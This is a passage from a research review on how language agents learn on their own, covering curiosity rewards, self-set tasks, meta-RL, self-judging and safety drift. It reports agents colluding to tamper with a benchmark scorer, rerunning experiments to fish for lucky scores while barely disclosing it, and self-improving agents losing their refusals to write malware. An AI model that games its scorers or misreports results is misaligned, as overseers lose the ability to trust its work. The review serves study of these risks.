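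The fifth step is easy here because a guest knows his own name. The framework treats such answers as ground truth, though a guest could lie. Liu and colleagues do list detecting and revising false knowledge as an open problem, and say researchers have done little work on it.

CML, the chatbot in the table, is a small-scale example of the framework. Its developer writes a few sample phrases for each action, such as "switch off the light in X". When a user says "turn off the light in the kitchen" and CML can't match the words to a sample, it treats the failure as a novelty. It finds the most similar known commands and asks whether the user wants the light off, on or in another colour. When the user chooses "off", CML adds "turn off the light in X" to its samples. To limit the risk of annoying people, it asks few questions, and when it has no good guess it asks the user to rephrase instead of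 offering random options.

Once an assistant learns a new phrase from one user, the phrase works for every user. In *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, Mazumder and Liu (2024) argue that assistants such as Siri and Alexa could become very knowledgeable if they learned even a tiny amount from each user when they got stuck. But a user who picked the wrong option when teaching a phrase would also change what it does for everyone else.

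### A language agent meets an undocumented tool

Now suppose a language agent is closing a company's monthly accounts. Its list of tools includes a command called "reconcile" with no description.

This gap is harder to detect than a new guest, because the agent has no list of known things to check against. A language model can guess what almost any command does from its name, and may not detect that it is guessing. Liu and van der Schaar note that models often misjudge whether they can do a task and can be wrong about which tools they have. The scaffold could help by flagging any tool that has no description and no entry in the agent's notes.

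If the agent does notice, the next steps follow the framework closely. The accounts don't balance, so the tool is relevant. It takes a month and an account number, which suggests it matches payments to invoices, but it might also alter entries. The agent can adapt by first finishing the parts of the job that don't need the tool. Reading the tool's help text carries almost no risk, but running it on the live accounts could change records that nobody can restore. So the agent experiments on a copy of the accounts.

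The agent still needs the equivalent of David's name. Liu and colleagues suggest asking a person, imitating another agent, trial and error, and reusing what worked in a similar setting. The agent could ask an accountant or search the logs for earlier uses of the command. It could also run the command on the copy for March, a month whose correct totals it knows. Getting those totals would be better evidence than a "completed" message, since a command can finish without an error and still match the wrong payments. The agent then writes a note that "reconcile" changes entries and gave the right totals for March, and that it hasn't tried the command on foreign currency.

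In this example, the agent notices the gap, decides it matters, finds the evidence and judges the result. But it learns by writing a note because its designers gave it a notes file. The framework offers little guidance on how an agent should choose among several ways of learning.

### Learning by watching, by doing, and by switching

That choice is central to the architecture that Dupoux and colleagues propose. It has two learning systems and a controller.

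System A learns by observation. It hides part of its data and learns to predict that part from the rest. Infants seem to learn in a similar way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. System B learns by action, adjusting what it does to increase its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A child learns to walk this way, by trial and error, and watching adults helps little at first.

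Each system has weaknesses that the other can reduce. System A can't select what data to collect and has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations, while System B may need an enormous number of attempts. System A can give System B a model of the world to plan with, and System B can act in ways that produce better data for System A. Imitation needs both, as when a child watches someone tie a knot, tries it, gets stuck and watches again. In today's language models, by contrast, engineers fix the order of the training stages in advance.

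System M, the controller, would do the switching. It doesn't process sights, sounds or movements itself. It reads a small set of internal signals, which fall into three groups:

- signals about knowledge, such as confidence, novelty, prediction error and how fast learning is progressing
- built-in alarms and attractions, such as an animal's response to a direct gaze or a fast-approaching object
- for agents with bodies, physical signals such as energy level or damage

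System M uses these signals to select what to connect and turn on. It can send new data to System A, start or stop learning in either system, set a goal for System B, or replay old memories. In a biological example, sleep, the brain shuts off most sensory input and most movement while it replays the day's events and learns from them.

If the agent's first trial of the undocumented tool produced a large prediction error, System M might stop the accounting and start exploring. If further trials stopped improving the agent's predictions, System M could switch it to watching how an accountant uses the tool. Once the predictions became reliable, System M would turn learning off and return the agent to the accounting.

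### Should the controller learn too?

Dupoux and colleagues propose hardwiring System M, the controller, so that its rules stay fixed while Systems A and B learn during an agent's life. A slower, outer process would design the controller, much as evolution shaped the brain. It would generate many agents, let each live a simulated life, score how well it did, and adjust the starting design of all three systems. This would take a lot of computation, because each lifetime provides only one data point and the outer process would need millions of them.

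They admit in a footnote that a fixed controller may seem extreme, since people clearly acquire new ways of learning, for example by going to school. They answer that a fixed controller can still allow this. It might always direct attention to a trusted teacher, who might recommend testing yourself before rereading a chapter. Systems A and B would then learn that study habit without any change to the controller's rule of attending to the teacher.

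Liu and van der Schaar take nearly the opposite view. They argue that lasting self-improvement requires metacognition, which means monitoring and directing one's own learning. Its three parts are knowing one's abilities and the available learning strategies, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. They call metacognition extrinsic when people or fixed code do these jobs, and intrinsic when the agent does.

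They give two reasons why a fixed learning loop eventually fails. The first is that the agent moves into new kinds of work. STaR's loop, in which the agent attempts problems and trains on its successes, suits questions with known answers but may be useless for fine motor skills. The second is that the agent improves past the point where the loop helps. For example, if its ability to produce solutions improves faster than its ability to check them, a loop that relies on the agent's own checking stops helping.

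Liu and van der Schaar's evidence comes mainly from case studies. STaR's model doesn't assess its own abilities or progress. Voyager does both, chooses its own next task, and did better than a version with an expert-designed curriculum. This supports letting an agent choose what to learn, but Voyager never changed how it learned, so it provides little evidence about letting an agent do that too. They acknowledge that their hypothesis needs systematic tests, and that few systems, if any, revise their own learning methods.

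A fixed controller that switches methods whenever progress stalls would avoid much of the trouble Liu and van der Schaar describe, because their examples mostly concern loops that apply one method to everything. The two positions still differ on whether the switching rule should itself change. A rule that relies on prediction error would not help an agent whose predictions are accurate but whose work is useless to its employer. An agent that could rewrite the rule might fix this, but it might also adopt an easy standard of success. Liu and van der Schaar accept that fully intrinsic metacognition could trap an agent in unproductive loops or lead it away from human values. They suggest sharing the decisions, for example by having people set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

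Keeping System M fixed would also provide less stability than it seems to. Dupoux and colleagues recommend that people be able to audit and constrain the controller, which is easier if its rules don't change. But the controller acts on signals from systems that do change. If System A became overconfident, the agent would stop exploring even though its rule, "explore when uncertain", had not changed. Auditors would therefore have to test the signals as well as the rules. If Dupoux and colleagues are right that fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away, there would be time to work out how to do this.

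### What GenericAgent does while its user is away

GenericAgent, which a joint laboratory of a Shenzhen company and Fudan University described in April 2026, already makes several of these decisions. It uses a language model with fixed weights and stores what it learns as facts, written procedures and scripts. It learns mostly from tasks that users assign, but it can also explore on its own.

A small script starts the exploration. By default it runs every six minutes and sends the agent a fixed prompt to consult its exploration procedure. If the agent has no list of ideas waiting, it makes one and scores each idea from four ratings out of 10:

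S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I

B, for breadth, is high when the agent has few skills in the idea's category. D, for depth, is high when the idea would improve a skill the agent uses often. The model estimates U, the practical usefulness, and I, the novelty. Suppose the idea is learning to merge spreadsheets. The agent has one spreadsheet skill and an average of four skills per category, so B = 10 × (1 − 1/5) = 8. It has used its spreadsheet skill five times and its most-used skill nine times, so D = 10 × 5/10 = 5. If the model rates usefulness at 7 and novelty at 4, the score is 2.4 + 1.0 + 2.1 + 0.8 = 6.3.

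The agent then experiments in a temporary folder, writes a report and adds what worked to its skills. It also records failures so that it doesn't repeat them. The weights in the formula can change too. If an idea scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the rating that contributed most loses 10% of its weight. If an idea scored below 5 but proved popular, the corresponding weight rises by 10%. This is a modest form of learning how to learn, though GenericAgent's developers say they don't yet have enough long-term data to show it works.

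One overnight session started after the user had been away for half an hour. The agent checked the computer's open network ports, wrote three monitoring programs, browsed technology sites, found two known security flaws in an installed software package, and corrected inconsistent names among its own files. Its rules prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes.

The developers chose this session from more than 500 as a demonstration, and they don't report whether what it produced ever helped the user. Their strongest measurements come from repeated tasks that people assigned. Over nine rounds of similar research on GitHub, the agent's token use fell from about 222,000 to 23,000. This is good evidence that the agent learns from experience, but it doesn't show that the agent chooses well what to explore.

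### Agents left without a task

GenericAgent has a detailed procedure for exploring. Szeider (2025) gave agents much less guidance in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* He ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that became its input for the next. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't normally start conversations. It couldn't run code or act on the outside world.

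All 18 runs produced sustained activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 devised a route-finding algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by tracing through the code without running it. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its memories. It then predicted only the general type of action, which is easier to get right. In the other seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature, often starting from identity puzzles such as the Ship of Theseus.

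The pattern depended heavily on the model. Agents pursued projects in all six runs with GPT-5 and o3 and turned to philosophy in all three with Claude Opus 4.1, while Grok 4 produced each pattern once. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its run, but this is only mildly reassuring because the runs were short and the agents had few tools. Szeider also didn't test whether anything the agents stored improved their performance on later tasks, so the experiment is stronger evidence that agents choose topics than that they learn.

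A larger test found much less initiative. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of realistic public-service records, such as hospital staffing plans and city budget proposals. The records contained problems a careful reader could find and fix. The open-ended instructions were "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task" and a request to explore the environment and decide what to do. With these instructions, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 32.4% of runs, they said they needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a summary of the files, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs.

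The agents read a lot but did little, which suggests that they had trouble with the decisions that come after exploration. They spent more than a quarter of all their turns rereading files. Telling them to look at the files and see what needed doing barely helped most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception. It worked on one of the planted problems in 87% of these runs, but in 35% of them it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the ten models were small or already old by late 2026, so the leading models might do better.

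### Does an agent told to explore initiate anything?

Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to proactively choose what to explore. The software also restarted the agent after every response, so it could hardly stay inactive. Claude Sonnet 4 was active in all three of Szeider's runs, but in Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs it produced a document or chose a task only 32.2% of the time. Although the two experiments defined activity differently, the gap suggests that much of the activity in Szeider's runs came from the prompt and the automatic restarts.

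Agents can also act without a task out of habit. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the task description with "xxxx" at points midway through agents' work. The models often kept issuing actions anyway.

One response is that no agent would count as self-initiated if human prompting ruled it out. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which describes an agent that sets its own tasks, says that such agents only appear to choose their own goals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) adds that the agent's designers built in a stage for generating tasks, and that engineers also design intrinsic rewards, the learning signals that some agents generate for themselves. Liu and van der Schaar accept that people start every agent, but for them what matters is who makes the decisions that shape the learning once it is under way.

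To judge whether learning is self-initiated, it seems right to ask separately who made each decision. If a manager tells a new employee to spend quiet afternoons learning the company's systems, the manager has decided that she will learn and when. She still decides what to study, whom to ask and whether she has understood. GenericAgent is in much the same position, except that it has also been given a formula for ranking topics. Szeider's agents chose their topics without a formula, but the decision to explore had already been made in their prompt.

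Researchers would need a different kind of test to find out whether an agent notices gaps in its knowledge for itself. They could give it ordinary accounting work that includes the "reconcile" command, without mentioning learning, and document the command fully in half the runs and not at all in the others. If the agent investigates the command only when the documentation is missing, it is responding to a gap in its knowledge. If it investigates equally often in both cases, it is exploring out of habit or because something in its prompt encourages it. Later tasks that need the command would show whether the agent remembered what it learned. Neither Szeider nor Kozachek and Srivastava ran a comparison like this. CML would pass a simple version of this test, since it asks about a phrase only when it can't match the words and stops asking once it has learned them.

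## Learning signals without a human teacher

Suppose the accounting agent has tested the "reconcile" command on a copy of the March accounts and got the totals it knew to be right. It can reasonably keep what it learned about the command. Nobody yet knows the right totals for April. The agent tries a new way of matching April's payments to invoices, and fewer payments are left unmatched. Either it has found better matches or it has started forcing wrong ones. To learn from April, the agent needs a learning signal, which is information about whether a change was an improvement.

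An accountant could provide that signal by checking the matches, but couldn't do so for every change an agent makes over thousands of tasks. Substitutes for a human teacher differ mainly in how much of the judgement comes from outside the agent.

### Results the world checks

Some tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A programming agent can run a set of tests, and a mathematical agent can submit a proof to the proof checker Lean. Reinforcement learning can use either result as a reward of 1 or 0.

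Checks like these also help agents correct themselves. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents wrote research papers and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. Most of the papers were about language models small enough for the agents to rerun the experiments. In the first of the 35 laboratories, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

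Work that passes a check can still be wrong. If someone mistypes a theorem, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A program that passes tests on three sample invoices may still mishandle a fourth in a foreign currency.

A check can also be too hard to pass for the agent to learn from it. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, compares the score of each attempt at a task with the average score of a group of attempts. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand tries, about 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. All eight attempts then get the same score, so the agent learns nothing from them. Long tasks have a related problem, because when an agent fails after 200 actions, the score doesn't show which action caused the failure.

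Most tasks have no such check. Dupoux and colleagues note that learning from action depends on well-specified rewards, which are rare in natural settings. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web form that appears to have been submitted, but the agent isn't told whether it filled in each field correctly.

### Rewarding surprise

An agent can instead generate a signal itself, called an intrinsic reward. The simplest kind rewards the agent when its predictions are wrong:

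r = −log p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the agent took, s′ is what happened next, and p is the probability the agent had given that outcome. (Systems that predict images often use the squared distance between the predicted and actual image instead.) The reward is 0 for an outcome the agent was certain of, and about 1.39 for one it gave a 1 in 4 chance. In an unfamiliar building, this reward keeps the agent moving towards rooms it hasn't seen.

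Rewarding surprise also has a well-known flaw, the "noisy television" problem. Suppose one room has a television that jumps to one of 100 channels at random whenever the agent presses the remote. The agent can never learn to guess the next channel more than 1% of the time, so every press continues to earn a reward of about 4.6. In a corridor where four outcomes seem equally likely at first, the agent initially earns 1.39, then almost nothing once it has learned how the corridor works. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore end up in front of the television. A language agent can get stuck in the same way on a server log full of random identifiers.

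In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions:

learning progress = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

Once the agent has learned that all the channels are equally likely, its error on the television stays at 4.6, so it earns 4.6 − 4.6 = 0 for watching. If studying the corridor reduces the error from 1.39 to 0.2, the agent earns 1.19, and then very little once there is nothing left to learn. The agent therefore gets little or no reward for studying what it can't learn or has already learned.

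Progress is harder to measure than surprise because the agent has to test its predictions on the same fresh data before and after learning, and chance differences between the two results can look like progress. Progress also isn't always useful, since an agent could spend weeks getting better at predicting the layout of suppliers' letterheads. Curiosity might lead the accounting agent to discover how "reconcile" handles foreign currency, but curiosity can't confirm the April totals, and it makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

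### Tasks the agent sets itself

Agents can also write their own practice problems, as long as something else supplies the answers. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, one language model both proposes and solves problems about short computer programs. As the proposer, it writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The interpreter checks the solution, so people supply neither the problems nor the answers.

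To stop the proposer from writing endless trivial sums, its reward depends on p, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − p if p is above 0, and 0 if p is 0

When the solver attempts a task eight times, the reward is 0.875 if it succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times. The reward is 0 if it always succeeds, because it has little left to learn from the task, and also 0 if it never succeeds, because there are no successes to reinforce.

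R-Zero, another 2025 system, favours tasks of medium difficulty. It samples several answers to each question and sets p to the share that match the most common answer. The main part of the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when half of the answers agree.

These rules stand in for learning progress by estimating whether a task is worth learning without first training on it. They can therefore reward tasks that stay unpredictable but teach nothing, a version of the noisy television problem. For example, the solver would only ever guess a coin toss correctly half the time, so a program that tossed a coin would keep earning Absolute Zero's proposer a reward of about 0.5. Absolute Zero prevents this by rejecting programs whose output varies from run to run. But a program can give the same output every time and still be unpredictable to the solver, for example by scrambling a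 long number and reporting whether the result is odd.

On average, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way did slightly better on programming and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems selected by people. An interpreter's exactness helps in those subjects. The accounting agent could use a similar method by inventing a ledger, hiding some entries and trying to recover them. This would teach it to use the software, but its invented invoices might not contain the mistakes that real customers make.

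### Learning from what happens next

Zhang and colleagues' method, called early experience, trains an agent on the consequences of its actions without scoring them. It starts with expert demonstrations of tasks such as buying a product on a shopping website. At each step of a demonstration, the agent also tries several actions of its own and records what happens, such as an error message after it enters an invalid date. The researchers tested two ways of learning from these records.

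In implicit world modelling, the model trains to predict the result s′ of each action a taken in state s. Its loss is the sum of −log p(s′ | s, a) over all the recorded actions. This is the formula for surprise again, but training reduces the surprise instead of rewarding the agent for seeking it. The model then trains on the expert's actions as usual.

In self-reflection, the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own actions and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. For example, it might note that a $30 red shirt is the right colour but exceeds the customer's $20 budget, while the expert's $15 blue shirt meets the style and price requirements. The model then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

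Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three to eight billion parameters in eight environments. Both methods beat plain imitation of the expert in every case. The table shows the largest model's success rates in five of the environments.

| Task | Imitation only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
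| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| Complex websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

World modelling helped most where actions had consistent results, as on the shopping site, while self-reflection helped most where the agent had to plan around several constraints. On the shopping site, early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation with all of them.

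When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives actually led to, its success on the shopping site fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to explanations that may contain invented facts. The problem seems wider than this one method, since they also cite earlier studies in which models often failed to improve by reflecting on their answers without outside feedback.

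Early experience removes the need for a reward, but it still needs expert examples. World modelling teaches the agent what an action does, and only the expert's example shows which action to prefer. Self-reflection also assumes that the expert was right. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives, partly because a larger set sometimes included another action that would have succeeded. Early experience also requires trying several actions from the same point, which is easy on a simulated website but not when one of the actions sends a payment.

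### Training an agent to explore

An agent that can try a task more than once might do better by using its first attempt to gather information. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little reason to, because it scores each attempt separately. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, which gives actions in early attempts some of the credit for later successes:

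G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ γ^(m−n) g(m, 0), summed over later attempts m

G(n, t) is the credit for the action at step t of attempt n. g(n, t) is the reward that the same attempt earns from that step onwards, and g(m, 0) is the total reward from a later attempt m. Both discount rewards more the later they come within an attempt. γ sets the weight given to later attempts, and was normally 0.6.

LaMer trains an agent over several attempts at the same task and gives actions in earlier attempts credit for later success. Suppose an agent playing Minesweeper clicks on a mine in its first attempt, remembers where it was, and wins its second. If a win is worth 1 at the start of the winning attempt, the losing click gets a credit of 0.6, or 0.36 if the win comes in the third attempt instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the click no credit. After each failure, the agent writes a reflection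 and reads it before trying again, and training also rewards the reflection according to how well the next attempt goes. Once training is over, the agent adapts only through what is in its context window.

Jiang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with both approaches, using the same number of attempts per training update. The table compares LaMer with the best ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested. Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes.

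| Task | Ordinary, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | Ordinary, up to three | LaMer, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Extra attempts barely helped the ordinary agent, which had learned to do much the same thing each time. LaMer's agent did worse on its first attempt in two of the three tasks but far better overall. It also did better on unfamiliar kinds of household chore. For example, it completed 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary agent.

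A γ of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and shopping, while Minesweeper benefited from a γ of 0.9, which puts more emphasis on later attempts. Adding a full record of earlier attempts to the agent's memory lowered its win rate in Minesweeper. The agent won 80.5% of games with only its reflections in memory, 74.4% with the reflections and the record, and 69.5% with the record alone.

LaMer makes better use of a learning signal but still relies on the environment to provide it, by showing whether the agent succeeded. Every attempt also starts from the same position, which isn't possible in some tasks. A client who receives a badly judged email, for example, will remember it when the next one arrives. This training best suits tasks where a failed first attempt does little harm.

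### The agent as its own judge

When no outside signal is available, an agent can judge its own work. One common way is to sample many answers to a question and reward those that match the most frequent answer. This often works, because a model's correct answers tend to agree while its mistakes vary. It fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

Suppose a model wrongly says in 60% of its answers that an expense is tax-deductible. Rewarding agreement among its answers will push that share towards 100%. Now suppose that, on a set of questions, the model's most common answer is right 80% of the time, while a single answer is right only 65% of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises from 65% to 80% and stops there, even though agreement reaches 100%. The remaining errors also become harder to find, because the model's answers to those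 questions no longer vary.

Repeated rounds can make the signal worse. R-Zero uses the solver's most common answer to each question as the answer key. Over three rounds, as the questions got harder, the share of correct answers in the key fell from 79% to 63%. Errors can also accumulate when lessons build on one another. If a judge wrongly approves 5% of lessons, and its errors are independent, a chain of ten lessons has about a 40% chance of containing at least one false lesson.

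Training can also reduce the variety of attempts an agent needs to discover its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made a model's attempts less varied than before training, even with a reliable success signal. With a reliable signal, the model at least converges on answers that work. An agent that rewards its own opinions may converge on a mistake and stop producing the alternatives that would expose it. Training then collapses, meaning that further rounds repeat the same answers without improving them.

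### Changing the score instead of the work

An agent can also interfere with whatever produces its reward, for example by rewriting a failing test so that it passes, which researchers call reward tampering. The tricks that Cursor's Composer learned were different because they exploited flaws in the reward without altering it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents had worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of a security benchmark. A test no longer provides an outside check if the agent can rewrite it. An agent that judges its own work can raise its reward without rewriting anything, by lowering its standards.

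An agent can also get a misleading score by measuring repeatedly and reporting the best result. The research group Epoch AI saw this when it asked two models to invent a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The technique had to match the gains from SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

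Both models then reran nearly identical experiments until they got better scores by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Suppose a useless technique's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. An agent that stored that result as a lesson would be learning from noise.

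The opposite mistake is to give up on a method that works. A newer model, Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and tried to implement the method, but gave up after several experiments had negative results. To avoid both mistakes, an agent needs to know how much its scores vary by chance and whether a failure came from the idea or its implementation.

### Can models tell good research from bad?

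Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

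Weak judgement would seriously handicap an agent that has to interpret its own results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its own set-up. An agent that recorded this finding in its notes could mislead every later project that relied on them.

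*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In this benchmark, a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, and each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. It measures how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert attempt at each task, with 24 experts taking part in all. A model that needs half as much computing as the expert gets a multiplier of 2.

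Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's run. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), but the model is ahead even at the lower end. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration has been more in search efficiency than in the quality of final results.

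The two sets of results are compatible because *TasteVal* gives the model a fixed problem and a score to improve, while much of Epoch's work requires judgements that an experiment can't settle, such as which finding matters most or whether a chart is clear. In *TasteVal*, the model has to decide which experiment will raise the score, and running it soon shows whether the model was right. But a score isn't enough by itself, since Owen and Bye's models also had one and used it to make chance variation look like progress.

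Choosing the problem is a different skill, which *TasteVal* deliberately leaves out. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A human researcher was estimated to agree on 77%, even though the benchmark included only pairs on which researchers had expressed strong confidence. Human judgement is therefore also a noisy learning signal, but a better one than the model's own judgement.

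### Where an agent can learn alone today

Agents have a usable learning signal today in formal mathematics, games, programming with thorough tests, and research where the aim is to improve a measured score. In each, an agent can try something, get a result that doesn't depend on its own judgment, and easily try again. Research scores can improve by chance, so they need extra safeguards, such as a final test on data the agent hasn't used and a limit on how many times it can take that test.

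Bookkeeping, online shopping and form-filling give an agent partial learning signals. Error messages and totals that don't balance reveal some mistakes, and the agent can learn much about how the software behaves by predicting its responses. But balanced accounts can still contain a payment matched to the wrong invoice, and the customer's complaint about it may take weeks to arrive. The accounting agent could practise on past months whose books an accountant has already checked, then ask for help with a sample of the April matches. It would still need some teaching, but far less.

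The learning signal is weakest for tasks that depend mainly on judging what is worth doing or whether the result is good, such as choosing a research question, designing a clear graphic or advising a client. Models can become good at such work by learning from people's judgements, as they already have with basic charts. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. But an agent practising such work alone would have no reliable way to tell whether it was improving.

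Most jobs combine these kinds of work. A programming agent can learn from tests whether its code runs, but the tests won't show whether a colleague will understand the code next year. If it learns only from the tests, it will probably improve much faster at writing code that runs than at writing code that colleagues can understand.

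## How learning can weaken safe behaviour

An agent's learning signal often leaves out safe behaviour. For example, a coding agent that learns from software tests gets rewarded for writing programs that run, but not for refusing to write a virus.

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in what a system tends to do as its updates accumulate. Some drift is useful, such as when an agent becomes more careful with foreign currency. Drift that makes an agent more likely to do harm has three main causes. Lessons from ordinary work can make the agent less likely to refuse or check. Training on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. And an attacker can plant false content that the agent stores and later acts on.

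### Agents that became less safe through ordinary work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" for self-improvement with unintended harmful results. They tested existing self-improving systems before and after learning. Some changed their weights, while others changed their memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps a system follows for each task). The table shows some of the results. SEAgent and SE-Agent are unrelated systems.

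| What changed | System | Safety measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 14-billion-parameter base model | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe tasks completed (lower is safer) | 39.5% | 55.3% |
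| Memory | SE-Agent, which fixes software bugs | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, which searches for better workflows | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

All four Absolute Zero models, which had trained on programming problems they set themselves, became less safe on every test. When Shao and colleagues reran the training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, it declined gradually throughout. But two of the four started as base models, which haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests as chat models have, so they were less safe to begin with.

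SE-Agent worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped, without any change to its weights. It had previously refused nearly all requests for malicious code, but with these strategies in its context window it refused barely half. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter of responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

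After 20 rounds of search on ordinary coding tasks, AFlow produced a workflow that looked harmless. The workflow generated three answers and had the model combine them or choose among them. This step favoured detailed answers, which are more dangerous than vague ones when the request is for malware.

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents pairs of similar tasks. In the first task, the agent wrote a tool, such as one for unpacking archives. In the second, it reused the tool where a careless one could do damage. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This is weaker evidence of drift because the study had no comparison with agents that wrote new code each time, and that code may have been just as careless.

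Drift can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and learned that refunds earn high ratings. Its unsafe responses jumped at round 60.

### Why harmless notes make agents more compliant

SE-Agent's notes were about fixing bugs, so it is not obvious why they should affect its refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues investigated why in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They had agents based on seven models carry out harmless web and household tasks and store what they learned. They then gave the agents harmful requests with those notes available. Every model complied with harmful requests more often on all three tests.

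The content of the notes, not their length, made the models comply with more harmful requests. To check whether a longer prompt was distracting the models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% before learning, 51% with its notes and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

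When the researchers read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, they found that most of the notes responsible described how to get something done, such as opening a container and putting an object inside. An agent that has done only harmless work has many examples of carrying on in its memory and none of stopping. Retrieving more notes at once made the problem worse.

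In other cases, the notes reminded the agent of the correct output format, so it succeeded at a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to do. This accounted for 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks. Such an agent is more competent but may be no less cautious. Any useful learning will have this effect on an agent that was already willing to do harm, so a rise in successful attacks can overstate the loss of caution.

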